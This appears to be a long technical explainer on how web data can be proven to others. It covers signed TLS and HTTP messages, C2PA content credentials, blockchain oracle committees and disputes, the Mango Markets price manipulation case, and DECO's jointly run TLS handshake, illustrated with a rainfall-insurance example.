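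The verifier always sees where the gaps are and how long they are. Otherwise the farmer could send his password and a request for the wet town's rainfall in one record, then request his own town's, and ask for the signature as soon as the first answer arrived. If he hid the first request along with the password, the wet town's figure would look like the answer to the second request. The two times stop a client from making an old price look recent by fetching it, holding the connection open for an hour and only then asking for a signature.

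A simpler idea from an IETF mailing list was to link the tags of successive records and sign only the last tag. Ritzdorf and colleagues rejected it for TLS 1.3 because a client that knows the session key can construct a different text with the same tag, and the signature would then be valid for both texts.

In tests with an Apache web server, TLS-N added less than 1.5 milliseconds to a request for up to 10 KB of data, a realistic size for a response to a program's query. Most of the processing time comes from making it possible to hide small parts of a page. The server took 283 milliseconds to process a Google search session of about 550 KB in 16-byte chunks, but only 11 milliseconds to process a slightly larger Wikipedia page in whole records. Signing took about 0.4 milliseconds in both cases. Checking a proof in a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain cost between $0.53 and $7.88 at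 August 2017 prices. The contract stored the site's public key in advance because the researchers knew of no system for checking a web certificate chain on a blockchain.

The verifier doesn't have to trust a notary, but it still has to trust the certification authorities, the site's figures and clock, and the site's ability to keep its key secret. If a content delivery network answers for the site, the network's machine handles the records and makes the signature, so the signature shows what the network sent.

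TLS-N requires new TLS software at both ends, but Ritzdorf and colleagues argued for signing in TLS because one extension would serve every program that uses it. Signing in the application would require a separate implementation for each protocol, and either giving the application access to the TLS key or managing a new key. The other three designs all require some of that extra work.

### Signed HTTP Exchanges: pages that anyone can deliver

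*Signed HTTP Exchanges* (Yasskin, 2024) specifies how a site can let others deliver its pages. A cache could serve a copy, and the reader's browser could treat it as coming from the original domain because the domain's owner had signed it.

The site signs the web address of the request, the response headers, and a start and an expiry time. One of the headers contains a hash of the page, so the signature also protects the page. The signed text begins with 64 spaces and a label, in the same format as the text a server signs in a TLS handshake. The label prevents an attacker from passing off a page signature as a handshake signature, or the reverse. The signing key belongs to a special kind of certificate for the domain, which certification authorities issued for this use.

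A browser rejects a signature that has expired or has a lifetime of more than seven days. A site cannot recall copies already in circulation, so the seven-day limit restricts how long an outdated or faulty page can pass as current. The signature also includes an address where the browser can check for updates on its validity.

With a signed exchange, the insurer's agent could accept the rainfall page from the farmer, a cache or another agent and still verify the domain, the address and the time of signing. It would have to compare that time with the date of the claim, because a five-day-old page showing 62 mm would still be valid. The seven-day limit makes the format less useful in a dispute six months later. A regulator could repeat the calculation, but could not rule out that someone had since stolen the key and backdated a signature.

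The specification distinguishes the publisher, who controls the server, from the author, who wrote the content, and covers only publishers. It also lists "over-signing" among its security risks. For example, if a site signed a response that contained a login cookie, someone could circulate the response and log other readers in to the same account. The format therefore suits a public rainfall page much better than Alice's bank page.

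The main supporters of Signed HTTP Exchange have since dropped it. Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, disabled its support in October 2025 and declared the feature at end of life in June 2026. A month later, *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (Google Trust Services, 2026) announced that the certification authority would stop issuing the special certificates within a day or two of that date. It explained that few had adopted the standard and nobody was developing it further, so it was drifting away from the rules for other web certificates.

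### RFC 9421: a signature on chosen parts of a message

*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), by Backman, Richer and Sporny, was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2024 and defines a general method for signing HTTP requests and responses. The method addresses a limit of TLS, which protects a single connection, while a message may cross several. A signature inside the message can remain valid across all of them.

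Suppose the farmer's client asks a weather site for the day's rainfall in the town of Ashby. A signed response could look like this, with the long hash and signature cut short:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:Tq4...:
Signature-Input: site=("@status" "content-type"
  "content-digest" "@authority";req "@path";req
  "@query";req);created=1796148000;
  expires=1796234400;keyid="weather-2026"
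Signature: site=:mR7...:

{"rain_mm": 12}
```

The Content-Digest header contains a hash of the body, which is the last line of the example. Signature-Input lists the parts of the message that the signature covers. It also gives the signing and expiry times, in seconds since 1970, and a name for the key. The parts marked "req" come from the client's request.

The server does not sign the raw bytes, because HTTP allows intermediaries to reorder headers, change their capitalization and make other harmless alterations. Instead, it writes out the covered parts in a fixed form, the "signature base":

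```
"@status": 200
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:Tq4...:
"@authority";req: weather.example
"@path";req: /rain
"@query";req: ?town=ashby
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-type"
  "content-digest" "@authority";req "@path";req
  "@query";req);created=1796148000;
  expires=1796234400;keyid="weather-2026"
```

The server signs this text. The insurer's agent rebuilds the same text from the response and the original request, then checks the signature with the site's public key. It must also hash the body and compare the result with the Content-Digest header. Otherwise, the farmer could change the body to 62 without changing the header, and the signature would still be valid.

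The standard lets each application choose which parts to sign, and anything outside the signature is open to alteration. In the rainfall example, leaving something out would have these effects:

| Left out of the signature | What the farmer could do |
|---|---|
| Content-Digest | Replace 12 with 62 |
| The query from the request | Present a wetter town's figure as Ashby's |
| The domain from the request | Present a figure from another site that uses the same key |
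| The times | Present last month's figure as today's |
| Every part of the message | Attach the signature to any response |

One of the standard's examples leaves the query unsigned because the server's answer in that case does not depend on it. A verifier therefore has to know what a particular application needs signed and reject signatures that cover less. Backman and colleagues also warn that an attacker can add headers that change how a program treats a message, and they advise verifiers to rely only on the signed parts.

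The standard also leaves the choice of key to the application. The name "weather-2026" is only a label, so the agent needs another reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the site. The application can even use a secret key shared by the signer and verifier. The standard still calls the result a signature, but anyone who holds the key could forge it, as with a TLS tag.

A client can get better evidence of freshness than a timestamp by asking the server to include a particular random number in the signature. The insurer's agent could pick the number and have the farmer's client pass it on, if the server supports such requests.

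Unlike TLS-N, the standard has no built-in way to hide part of a page. The Content-Digest header is a single hash of the whole body, so a verifier needs the whole body to check it. Alice would have to hand over her complete bank page or add a zero-knowledge proof about the signed page.

### C2PA: a signature that stays with the file

HTTP signatures sit in headers, which a browser normally discards when someone saves a page or downloads a document. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches the signature to the file. C2PA released the first version in December 2021. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, and its main examples of files with Content Credentials are photos and videos.

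A camera or editing program that supports the standard adds a signed manifest to each file. According to C2PA's specification, the manifest contains statements about the file, such as the camera model and the edits. One of them is a "hard binding", a hash that ties the manifest to the file's content. Someone who uses the file in a new work may remove some statements, for example for privacy, if they record the removal, but they may not remove the hard binding or the list of edits.

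Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, in January 2024, the signer has had to be the product, either software or a device, that generated the manifest. The same version removed the fields that named people. To get a certificate, the product must pass a conformance and security evaluation, and C2PA may also require evidence from the hardware at enrolment. A verifier traces the certificate back to a certification authority on C2PA's trust list. C2PA (2025) compares this list with those that already support certificates for websites and for electronic documents in the European Union.

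A valid credential shows that an approved product signed the file and that nobody has altered the content since, but it does not by itself show which website or news agency published it. To identify publishers, IPTC, a standards body for the news media, keeps a separate list of their certificates. Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, NTB and RTÉ joined the list once IPTC accepted certificates from the certification authority GlobalSign.

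The trust list has been changing. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page, early adopters used an interim list until C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026. In February the public Verify tool still used the interim list, so it could fail to recognize a certificate that the new list covers. Software can consult both lists during the transition, but it must show users which one a certificate came from.

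C2PA also lets a signature remain verifiable after the signing certificate expires. When the product signs a manifest, it can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. A later reader can then confirm that the product signed while its certificate was valid. The timestamp would help the insurer's regulator because a thief who stole the key last week could not make a signature with a six-month-old timestamp, as long as the authority is honest about the time.

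Credentials often get lost in copying. A platform that recompresses or resizes a photo changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches. Other software removes the manifest altogether. Without provenance, the file could be a forgery or a genuine photo shared in the usual way. The standard has offered a partial remedy since version 2.2. *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, a conference report from a certification authority, explains that a digital watermark in the image can help software find the lost manifest.

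Support for text is much newer than support for images. C2PA announced manifests for plain text documents in February 2026 with version 2.3. Version 2.4 defines three methods for text. The first hides the manifest in invisible characters, which can survive copying and pasting. The second puts it in a comment or an opening block of a structured document. The third adds it to the head of a web page, either in full or as a link to a manifest elsewhere. A software library titled *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements these methods.

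writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, an independent program for web pages, shows how easily the third method breaks. The hash covers the exact bytes of the page, apart from the manifest if the page contains it in full. If a publishing system changes the quotation marks in the code, or a delivery network removes unneeded spaces, the hash no longer matches. The publisher has to sign after the last program that rewrites the page. The program was at version 0.1.0 in August 2026. It embeds manifests and checks hashes, but leaves signatures and trust lists to other software.

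Many agents never see the original page. A search tool may strip out the HTML and return a few paragraphs, which removes any manifest in the page's head. A manifest encoded in the text as invisible characters might survive, but its hash would not match if the tool had shortened or reworded the text. C2PA works best for agents when the tool delivers the complete original file.

### Why sites do not sign

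Computing the signature is a small part of the work. TLS-N took only a millisecond or two for a short response, and a site can sign a public page once and send the same copy to everyone. The harder work is protecting a signing key on public-facing servers, replacing it from time to time, and keeping old public keys available for as long as a dispute might arise. With RFC 9421, the site would normally also have to complete a response before hashing it, which delays pages it could otherwise send piece by piece.

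Personalized pages need a new signature for every visitor. A news site may combine an article with advertisements, recommended links and the reader's account name, so no two readers receive the same bytes. Many sites also use a delivery network that compresses or reformats pages, which can break a signature made by the site's own server. If the network signs the page after making these changes, the signature authenticates the network's version.

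A signature also exposes the site to liability. Suppose the weather site published 62 mm by mistake and corrected it an hour later. The farmer could keep the signed error as permanent evidence, and an insurer that had paid out might try to recover the money from the site. The site would find a signed page harder to disown than a screenshot. It would carry this risk, while the farmer and the insurer would get most of the benefit.

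Low demand has probably held back signing more than any technical obstacle. Ordinary readers already get a secure connection from HTTPS and rarely need to prove what they read. Signed HTTP Exchanges failed to spread even though a Google engineer wrote the specification and a large delivery network and a certification authority supported it. That failure is imperfect evidence of low demand for proof, because the format mainly helped caches deliver pages and its signatures expired within a week.

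Agents could create more demand, but many sites are trying to keep them out. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare moved in July 2025 to block AI crawlers unless a site allows them. By mid-2025, a crawler from the AI company Anthropic was collecting 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back. A site that loses readers this way has little reason to spend money making its pages more useful to agents. A site that charges agents for access might have more reason to do so, because it could charge more for signed answers.

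### The case for making signatures compulsory

If sites have too little to gain from signing, a regulator could require it. Kutsenok (2025), a cryptography researcher at Reclaim Protocol, presented a petition for such a requirement to the IETF's HTTP working group in June 2025. Reclaim develops web proofs, which would be less necessary if websites signed their responses.

The petition concerns downloaded documents, such as bank statements and activity records, that people have to show to someone who often cannot check where they came from. RFC 9421 already provides a standard signature. The petition asks policymakers, regulators and platforms to consider requiring it where they expect users to share such records. Kutsenok would welcome voluntary adoption, but argues that official backing could give consumers and recipients a clearer basis for trust. He also asked the working group about known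 deployment problems.

A law could not simply name RFC 9421. Backman and colleagues describe the standard as a toolkit and list what each application must decide, including which parts to sign, which algorithms to accept and how to find the key. If the law left these choices open, a bank could sign only the status code of its response and claim to comply. The law would need a detailed profile for bank statements and perhaps another for activity records.

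The signature would also have to reach the person who needs it. A customer who downloads a statement as a PDF normally doesn't save the HTTP headers that contain the signature, or the details of the request. Banks or browser makers would have to provide a way to save these with the file. A signature inside the PDF would avoid this problem, at least for downloaded statements.

Privacy is harder to protect. With the whole-page hash, Alice would have to show her entire statement to prove one line of it, unless the law also required signatures on separate parts. Compulsory signatures would also let thieves prove that stolen records are genuine, which is already a reason not to sign everything. A bank could reduce this risk by signing only when the customer asks, and then only a short document with the necessary facts.

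The case for a legal duty to sign is therefore strongest for a narrow group of regulated institutions that already issue formal records. A bank knows its customers, has its own lawyers and security staff, and produces statements in a fixed format. The duty would be much harder to justify for a small weather site that anyone can read for free, and a national law might not apply to foreign sites.

### Web Bot Auth: signatures from agents to sites

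The IETF is now working on a way to apply RFC 9421 to automated traffic, in which agents rather than websites do the signing. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol, known as Web Bot Auth, that lets a website recognize the automated programs that visit it. At present, a site often relies on the name a program sends, which anyone can copy, or on its network address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers.

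Under the protocol, an agent's operator publishes a list of public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes the list's address in it. The website fetches the list, finds the right key and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that list signed the covered parts of the request, but not that the operator is honest or that the agent has permission to do what it asks. The site decides whether to admit the agent, limit its traffic or block it.

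The minimum signature covers the website's domain, the address of the agent's key and a validity period, which the draft recommends limiting to 24 hours. Anyone who copied such a signature could use it for any request to the same site until it expired. Agents can restrict the requests it works for by also signing the path and method, for instance to show that they only want to read a page. The draft does not require agents to sign the body of a request, because most automated requests have no body, and hashing one would force agents to hold data they could otherwise send immediately.

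None of this helps the insurer's agent prove what a weather site sent back. The site would know which agent had asked for the rainfall data, but it would still send an ordinary HTTPS response, which the agent or its operator could alter afterward. The protocol gives websites the control they want over the automated visitors that Bandara and colleagues describe them blocking.

The draft recommends signing one response, the list of keys that the agent's operator publishes. The operator signs the list with every key it contains, and each signature covers the domain, a hash of the content, and start and expiry times. A weather site could publish its own keys at a fixed address and sign its rainfall figures in much the same way, but the draft does not recommend that websites do this.

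## Networks of reporters for smart contracts, 2017 to 2026

Few websites sign what they serve, and a smart contract cannot safely open an HTTPS connection. The usual workaround is to use several reporters, or nodes, which are servers run by different operators. Each node fetches the same figure over ordinary HTTPS and signs what it reads, and a contract combines the reports into one value. The contract checks the nodes' signatures but has nothing from the website to check, so it relies on most of the nodes being honest.

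Chainlink, the largest service of this kind, outlined the idea in a 2017 white paper. By May 2025, its networks secured 68% of the value that depended on oracles across all blockchains, according to *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Most of its customers are lending and trading contracts that need prices, so the example here is the dollar price of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

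### One update, from request to stored price

Chainlink's ETH price feed on Ethereum has 31 nodes. *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) describes the seven-step procedure for updating the feed. The procedure is designed to work as long as fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty, which here means at most 10. A faulty node may have crashed, have a bug or be set up to report false data.

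1. One node acts as leader, under a pseudo-random rule that changes the leader from time to time. It asks every node for the current price.
2. Each node reads the price from its own data source, signs it and sends it back.
3. Once 21 nodes have answered, the leader waits a short time for the slower ones.
4. The leader sorts the prices from lowest to highest and sends the list to every node, with the signatures, as a report.
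5. Each node checks the signatures and whether an update is due. For ETH, it is due if an hour has passed since the last one or the price has moved by more than 0.5%. If so, the node signs the report.
6. When 11 nodes have signed, the report is ready. At most 10 nodes are faulty, so at least one honest node has checked it.
7. The nodes wait for staggered periods before sending the report to the contract, to avoid paying for unnecessary copies. The contract checks the signatures, stores the median (the middle price in the list) and ignores later copies.

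Other contracts can then read the stored price. The feed's contract pays every node whose price is in the report, and pays extra to the node that delivered the report to cover the transaction fee. Breidenbach and colleagues found that a delivery used about 291,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, which cost about $1.75 at the 2020 prices they assumed. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version in which the nodes first agree on an outcome and can then derive several reports from it.

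Users also have to trust the contract's owner, who can add and remove nodes. The 2021 document suggests limiting this power, for example by requiring several independent signatures or a waiting period for any change.

### Seven reporters and the middle value

To see what the median protects against, suppose a smaller committee of seven nodes reports the price of ETH and the contract receives all seven reports.

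| Situation | Reports in order, in dollars | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All seven are honest | 2,998; 2,999; 3,000; 3,001; 3,002; 3,004; 3,006 | 3,001 |
| Three lie upward | 3,001; 3,002; 3,004; 3,006; 9,000; 9,000; 9,000 | 3,006 |
| Three lie downward | 1; 1; 1; 2,998; 2,999; 3,000; 3,001 | 2,998 |
| Four lie upward | 3,002; 3,004; 3,006; 9,000; 9,000; 9,000; 9,000 | 9,000 |
| All seven read the same wrong website | 3,900, seven times | 3,900 |

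Three false reports can move the median only as far as the highest or lowest honest report. The median is the fourth of the seven values in order, so four reports are at least as high as it is, and at most three of those are false. At least one honest report is therefore at or above the median, and by the same reasoning at least one is at or below it. If the contract took the average instead, three reports of $9,000 would raise the price to about $5,573.

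Chainlink's rule would tolerate only two dishonest nodes out of seven, because some nodes may not answer. The leader cannot tell a crashed node from a slow one, so it must be able to proceed with five reports. If three of those five were false, the median could be false too.

In the last row of the table, every node accurately reports the website's wrong price, so the range of honest reports contains only that price. Adding more nodes would not help unless they used other sources. Seven companies that all buy prices from the same supplier provide little more protection than one, so someone choosing a feed needs to know which websites the nodes read as well as who runs them.

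### When honest reporters disagree

Zhai and colleagues collected 84,097 of Chainlink's ETH price reports from March 2021 to June 2025. In one of them, two nodes gave the price of ETH as about $27 billion, while all the others put it between $3,861 and $3,892. The median was unaffected. The cause is unknown because finding it would require the nodes' internal logs.

The median gives less protection when honest prices are far apart. The researchers set aside incomplete reports and those with suspicious outliers, then treated the prices in the remaining 72,711 reports as honest. In the most extreme case, the prices ran from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a gap equal to 13.13% of the median, and the protocol would have accepted any price in that range. The market was moving so fast that the price on one exchange changed by more than 10% within minutes.

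The researchers then simulated what ten colluding nodes could have done with these reports. Under an honest leader, the ten can only submit false prices. If one of them is the leader, it can also keep the 21 reports that suit it best and claim that the others arrived too late. In the worst case, a colluding leader shifted the price by an average of 8.47%, compared with 3.57% under an honest leader. But in about nine updates out of ten, the average shift was less than 0.5%, even with a colluding leader.

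A single false price can still be expensive. The lending platform Aave lets outsiders repay a risky loan in return for the borrower's collateral at a discount. Thirteen such repayments relied on the price from that most extreme report. If ten nodes, including the leader, had pushed the price down, the outsiders would have received about 152 ETH too much on average, worth nearly $500,000.

Zhai and colleagues suggest reducing the share of potential liars in the committee and replacing the median with a method that discards the highest and lowest reports and averages a selection spread across the rest. With at most five liars among 31 nodes, the highest and lowest prices the liars could produce would differ by no more than a quarter of the range of honest reports. In a test with 25 reports, this method used only about 5% more gas than the median.

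### Deposits, penalties and disputes

A median limits the effect of a false report but does not punish the node that sent it. Some networks therefore require each node to put down a deposit, often called a stake, which it loses if it reports falsely.

Suppose that liars stand to gain G if a false value goes through and to lose deposits worth B if someone exposes them in time. Let q be the probability of exposure. Lying has a negative expected return if

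qB > (1 − q)G, or B > G(1 − q)/q.

In the seven-node committee, four nodes must lie to control the median, so B is four deposits. If a false price is worth $1 million and the chance of exposure is one half, the four deposits must total more than $1 million, or more than $250,000 each. The calculation must include the gain from every contract that uses the feed, so a deposit that is large enough when one contract uses the feed may be too small when a hundred do.

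The network also needs a way to establish that a node lied. Penalizing any node whose report is far from the median could punish honest nodes, because their reports can differ by hundreds of dollars, as in the ETH data. It would also encourage nodes to copy whatever they expect the others to report, and four colluding nodes could cause the three honest ones to lose their deposits. Proof of what the website sent would be a fairer basis for a penalty, but ordinary HTTPS does not provide it.

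An optimistic oracle uses deposits without a standing committee. Anyone may propose a value, and it stands unless someone disputes it in time. UMA, one of the services that Allen and colleagues list, takes its product's name from this approach. In the rainfall example, it could work like this:

1. The farmer proposes "62 mm" and puts down a deposit.
2. A waiting period begins, perhaps two days. If nobody objects, the insurance contract accepts 62 and pays.
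3. If the insurer sees that the site says 12 mm, it disputes the figure and puts down a deposit of its own.
4. An arbiter decides who is right. This may be a panel, or a vote among people who hold the oracle's own currency. The loser forfeits the deposit, and part of it goes to the winner.

The same formula applies, with B as the farmer's deposit. If the policy pays $10,000, the necessary deposit depends heavily on how likely someone is to catch a false claim:

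| Chance that a dispute succeeds | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1,111 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 10% | $90,000 |

Someone therefore has to keep watching. The insurer has a reason to, because it would lose the $10,000. A stranger would check only if the expected reward covered the cost, and there would be few rewards to collect if deposits deterred nearly all lies. The arbiter must also be hard to corrupt. If the farmer could buy a majority of the votes for less than the policy pays, he could win any dispute and take the insurer's deposit as well.

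An optimistic oracle is cheap when nobody objects, and it can handle questions that have no simple numerical answer. The waiting period makes it unsuitable for a lending contract that needs a new price within minutes. It also depends on the weather site's page staying unchanged until the arbiter has checked it.

### PDFS: a contract run by the publisher

The weather site could also publish its figures directly for contracts to use, which would make a committee unnecessary. Guarnizo and Szalachowski designed the Practical Data Feed Service (PDFS) in 2018 to let sites do this.

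The site first sets up its own contract on the blockchain. It then signs a short file, the manifest, which gives the contract's address and the format of the data, with the private key of its TLS certificate. The farmer and the insurer check this signature once, when they draw up their insurance contract, and write the address of the site's contract into it.

The site keeps its figures in a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes that TLS-N also uses. After each update, the site sends the final hash, called the root, to its contract, along with a proof that the new tree only adds to the old one. The contract rejects any update that changes or removes an earlier entry.

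To make a claim, the farmer downloads the day's entry and the hashes that connect it to the root. He submits them to the insurance contract, which passes them to the site's contract. That contract recomputes the root and compares it with the roots it has stored. If the farmer had changed 12 to 62, the roots would not match. In a tree of about a million entries, the check needs about 20 hashes. It cost about $0.11 in the designers' tests, and more than half of that was for parsing the data format. Without the parsing, the check used about 87,000 gas, compared with nearly 1.9 million for the signature check in TLS-N's contract code.

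PDFS also lets the farmer send his question through the blockchain if a site stops answering. Everyone can then see the question and any failure to reply, which puts pressure on the site but cannot make it answer.

The site can still publish a false figure, or publish 12 mm and later add an entry of 62 mm for the same day. The tree preserves both entries, so the insurance contract needs a rule for choosing between them. Guarnizo and Szalachowski suggest a waiting period or a second provider. Someone who stole the site's blockchain key could also add false entries, although the site could see them and lock its own contract against further updates.

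PDFS requires no changes to TLS, but like the signing schemes, it depends on the site's cooperation. The site can earn income by having its contract charge for each check.

### Deployed services and academic designs

Finkbeiner and Almashaqbeh (2025), in *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", classify oracle services by what they can do, by their security assumptions and guarantees, and by their architecture. They also ran experiments on deployed services to examine how mature, widely used, fast and easy to use they are. Their three headings bring out the differences between the designs described so far:

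| | Committee | Optimistic oracle | PDFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Frequent updates of public data | Publicly checkable facts, after a delay | Whatever the publisher offers |
| Main assumption | Enough honest nodes with sound sources | An alert challenger and an honest arbiter | An honest publisher with safe keys |
| Architecture | Nodes report and a contract takes the median | One party proposes and others may dispute | The publisher posts roots and users bring entries |

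Deployed services can differ considerably from the designs in research papers. Some researchers call an oracle decentralized only if anyone may join and all members have equal powers. Chainlink chooses the nodes for its price feeds and doesn't currently admit outsiders. This makes it harder for an attacker to add many fake nodes, but users have to trust Chainlink's choice.

Zhai and colleagues describe two research protocols, one that needs only a simple majority of honest nodes and one that uses fewer messages. Both relax the guarantee that the result stays within the range of honest reports. Earlier work had assumed that the width of this range was negligible, which does not hold in the ETH data.

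Caldarelli (2025), in *From Oracle Choice to Oracle Lock-In*, found that projects overwhelmingly prefer an outside oracle service to building their own when a viable one exists. This saves work and gives them access to an established network, but many contracts then depend on the same committee, so an agent that compares prices from two lending platforms may be reading the same feed twice.

### Mango Markets and a manipulated price

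An oracle can accurately report a price that someone has manipulated. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million out of Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts.

Eisenberg held positions on Mango that gained value when the price of its token, MNGO, went up. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, including AscendEX, and the price rose sharply. Mango's oracle passed on the higher price. On paper, his positions were now worth enough for him to borrow the $110 million against them. When the price of MNGO fell, his positions no longer covered the debt.

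The scheme could work even if the oracle reported accurately, because people really had traded MNGO at the high price. Seven honest nodes reading those exchanges would have agreed on the price, and a signature from each exchange would only have confirmed it. Mango's contracts valued collateral at the latest market price, which a single buyer could push far from what a thinly traded token was worth. Averaging the price over several hours or limiting borrowing against MNGO would have made the scheme more expensive. Both safeguards concern how a contract uses a price, so better evidence of where the price came from would not replace them.

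A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out two of the convictions and acquitted him of a third charge. One reason was that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) says prosecutors had argued that a contractor's staff in Manhattan helped identify the manipulation and that an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, had tried to withdraw MNGO. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes.

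On the wire fraud charge, the judge also found no material misrepresentation. His ruling did not establish that everything a platform's code permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market and did not consider Mango's rules relevant to them. The ruling left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry Eisenberg on the two vacated charges.

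### Why a committee cannot read a private account

A committee can report ETH prices and rainfall because every node can fetch them independently. Alice's credit score is behind a login, so she would have to give her bank password to all seven operators. The bank might also block seven logins from unfamiliar machines.

Publishing the result would also let anyone see Alice's score, because in Chainlink's design the report contains every node's observation and goes onto a public blockchain.

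Alice could instead give her password to a single node, but the contract would have no other reports to compare with that node's answer. This is safe only if the node runs inside a sound trusted execution environment, as in Town Crier. Otherwise, Alice has to log in herself and prove the score to the committee without revealing her password or the rest of the page.

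## Sharing the client's side of the connection, 2019 to 2026

A user can prove her credit score to a stranger without revealing her password if the stranger helps her open the connection to the website. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) described how to do this with current versions of TLS, without trusted hardware or changes to the website. The user, as prover, and the stranger, as verifier, act together as one TLS client and appear to the website as an ordinary visitor.

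The 2013 TLSNotary protocol also withheld part of a key from the client, but it relied on a key derivation method that TLS 1.2 removed. DECO uses two-party computation (2PC) instead.

In the rainfall example, suppose the weather site now shows its figures only to farmers who log in, so the insurer's agent cannot fetch the page itself.

### Two halves of a handshake

DECO relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts. For example, the number 5 can be split between two parties using a clock with 17 hours, where 17 is the same as 0. One party gets a random number, say 14, and the other gets 8. The shares add up to 22, which is 5 on this clock, but a party with only one share learns nothing about the total.

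The two parties need shares like these of the secret that the TLS handshake creates. Most websites now use an elliptic curve for the handshake. Each point on the curve is a pair of numbers (x, y), and a fixed rule adds two points to give a third. Multiplying a point by 4 means adding four copies of it. On the curves used in practice, nobody can feasibly work out the multiplier from the result.

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 on the 17-hour clock is small enough to follow by hand. Its public starting point is G = (5, 1). In TLS 1.2 the three-party handshake then runs like this:

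1. The farmer's client opens the connection. The site picks a secret number, 4, and replies with its certificate and the signed point 4G = (3, 1).
2. The client forwards all this to the insurer's agent, which checks the certificate and the signature for itself. The agent picks its own secret, 3, and gives the client 3G = (10, 6).
3. The client picks 2 and computes 2G = (6, 3). It adds the agent's point to its own and sends the sum, (9, 16), to the site.
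4. The site multiplies (9, 16) by 4 and gets (5, 1). TLS uses only the first coordinate, so the secret is 5.
5. The client multiplies the site's point by 2 and gets (13, 7). The agent multiplies it by 3 and gets (0, 11). These two points add up to (5, 1), but neither party has both.

The site has followed the standard protocol throughout. Real curves use numbers about 256 bits long, so the client can't guess the agent's part.

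### From two points to a set of keys

The client and the agent now each have a point, but the next step of TLS needs the first coordinate of the sum. For points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the addition rule is

λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), x = λ² − x₁ − x₂.

In the example, λ = (11 − 7)/(0 − 13). On the 17-hour clock, −13 is the same as 4, so λ = 4/4 = 1. Then x = 1 − 13 − 0 = −12, which is the same as 5. The parties have to do this calculation without showing each other their points.

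They build it from a small exchange that turns a product into a sum. Suppose the client has 3 and the agent has 7. The client encrypts its 3 with the Paillier method, which lets others do arithmetic on a number they cannot read. The agent multiplies the encrypted number by 7, subtracts a random 9 and sends the result back. The client decrypts it to get 12. The client's 12 and the agent's 9 add up to 21, the product of 3 and 7, and neither side learns the other's original number.

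With this exchange, the addition rule takes three stages:

1. To divide, each party picks a random number, r₁ or r₂. Together they compute d = (x₂ − x₁)(r₁ + r₂) and reveal it. The random factor hides the difference between the coordinates. Each party divides its own r by d, and the two results add up to 1/(x₂ − x₁).
2. They multiply these shares by their shares of y₂ − y₁. This gives λ₁ and λ₂, which add up to λ.
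3. To square λ, they use λ² = λ₁² + 2λ₁λ₂ + λ₂². Each squares its own share, and only the middle term needs another exchange. The client then subtracts x₁ and the agent subtracts x₂.

They finish with two numbers that add up to the secret, such as 14 and 8.

TLS next puts the secret through a hash-based function to derive the session keys. A garbled circuit is better suited to this step because hashing works on single bits. One party writes the calculation as a network of logic gates. It replaces every possible 0 and 1 with a random label and encrypts each gate's outputs so that only someone with the right input labels can decrypt them. The other party works through the gates, seeing the labels but not the bits they stand for. It gets the labels for its own inputs by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver takes one of two messages without the sender learning which.

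Much of the work in running a garbled circuit comes from its AND gates. Zhang and colleagues estimated that adding the two points inside a circuit would take more than 900,000 AND gates, not counting the division. After the conversion to shares, the circuit only has to add two numbers, which takes about 768. Deriving the keys takes about another 779,000.

The circuit's output depends on the cipher. Some TLS 1.2 ciphers use one key to encrypt a record and another to compute its tag. With these, the client gets the whole encryption key but only a share of the tag key, and the agent gets the other share. AES-GCM uses a single key for both, so the client and the agent each get a share of it.

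### Where the forgery fails

The rest of the session, with a cipher that has separate keys, goes as follows.

1. The agent supplies a template for the request: the day's rainfall in Ashby, with a blank for the password. The client fills in the blank, and the two compute the tag jointly. The tag function hashes twice. The client does the long first hash alone and they share only the short second one, so a long request costs hardly more than a short one.
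2. The client sends the request and receives the encrypted response. It can decrypt the response and read "12 mm", but it cannot yet check the tag or make a new one.
3. The client sends the agent the encrypted request, the encrypted response and its own share of the tag key. This is its commitment.
4. The agent releases its share of the tag key. The client puts the shares together and checks that the response is genuine.
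5. The client proves to the agent, in zero knowledge, that the request fits the template and that the response supports the claim.

The forgery that turned 12 into 62 becomes impossible at step 3. The farmer can encrypt "62 mm", but he can't produce a valid tag for it because the agent still holds half of the tag key. A forgery made after step 4 is too late, as in the 2013 protocol.

The order of these steps matters more than the final proof. Zhang and colleagues rejected a simpler scheme, a zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary recorded session, because the client could have forged the recording.

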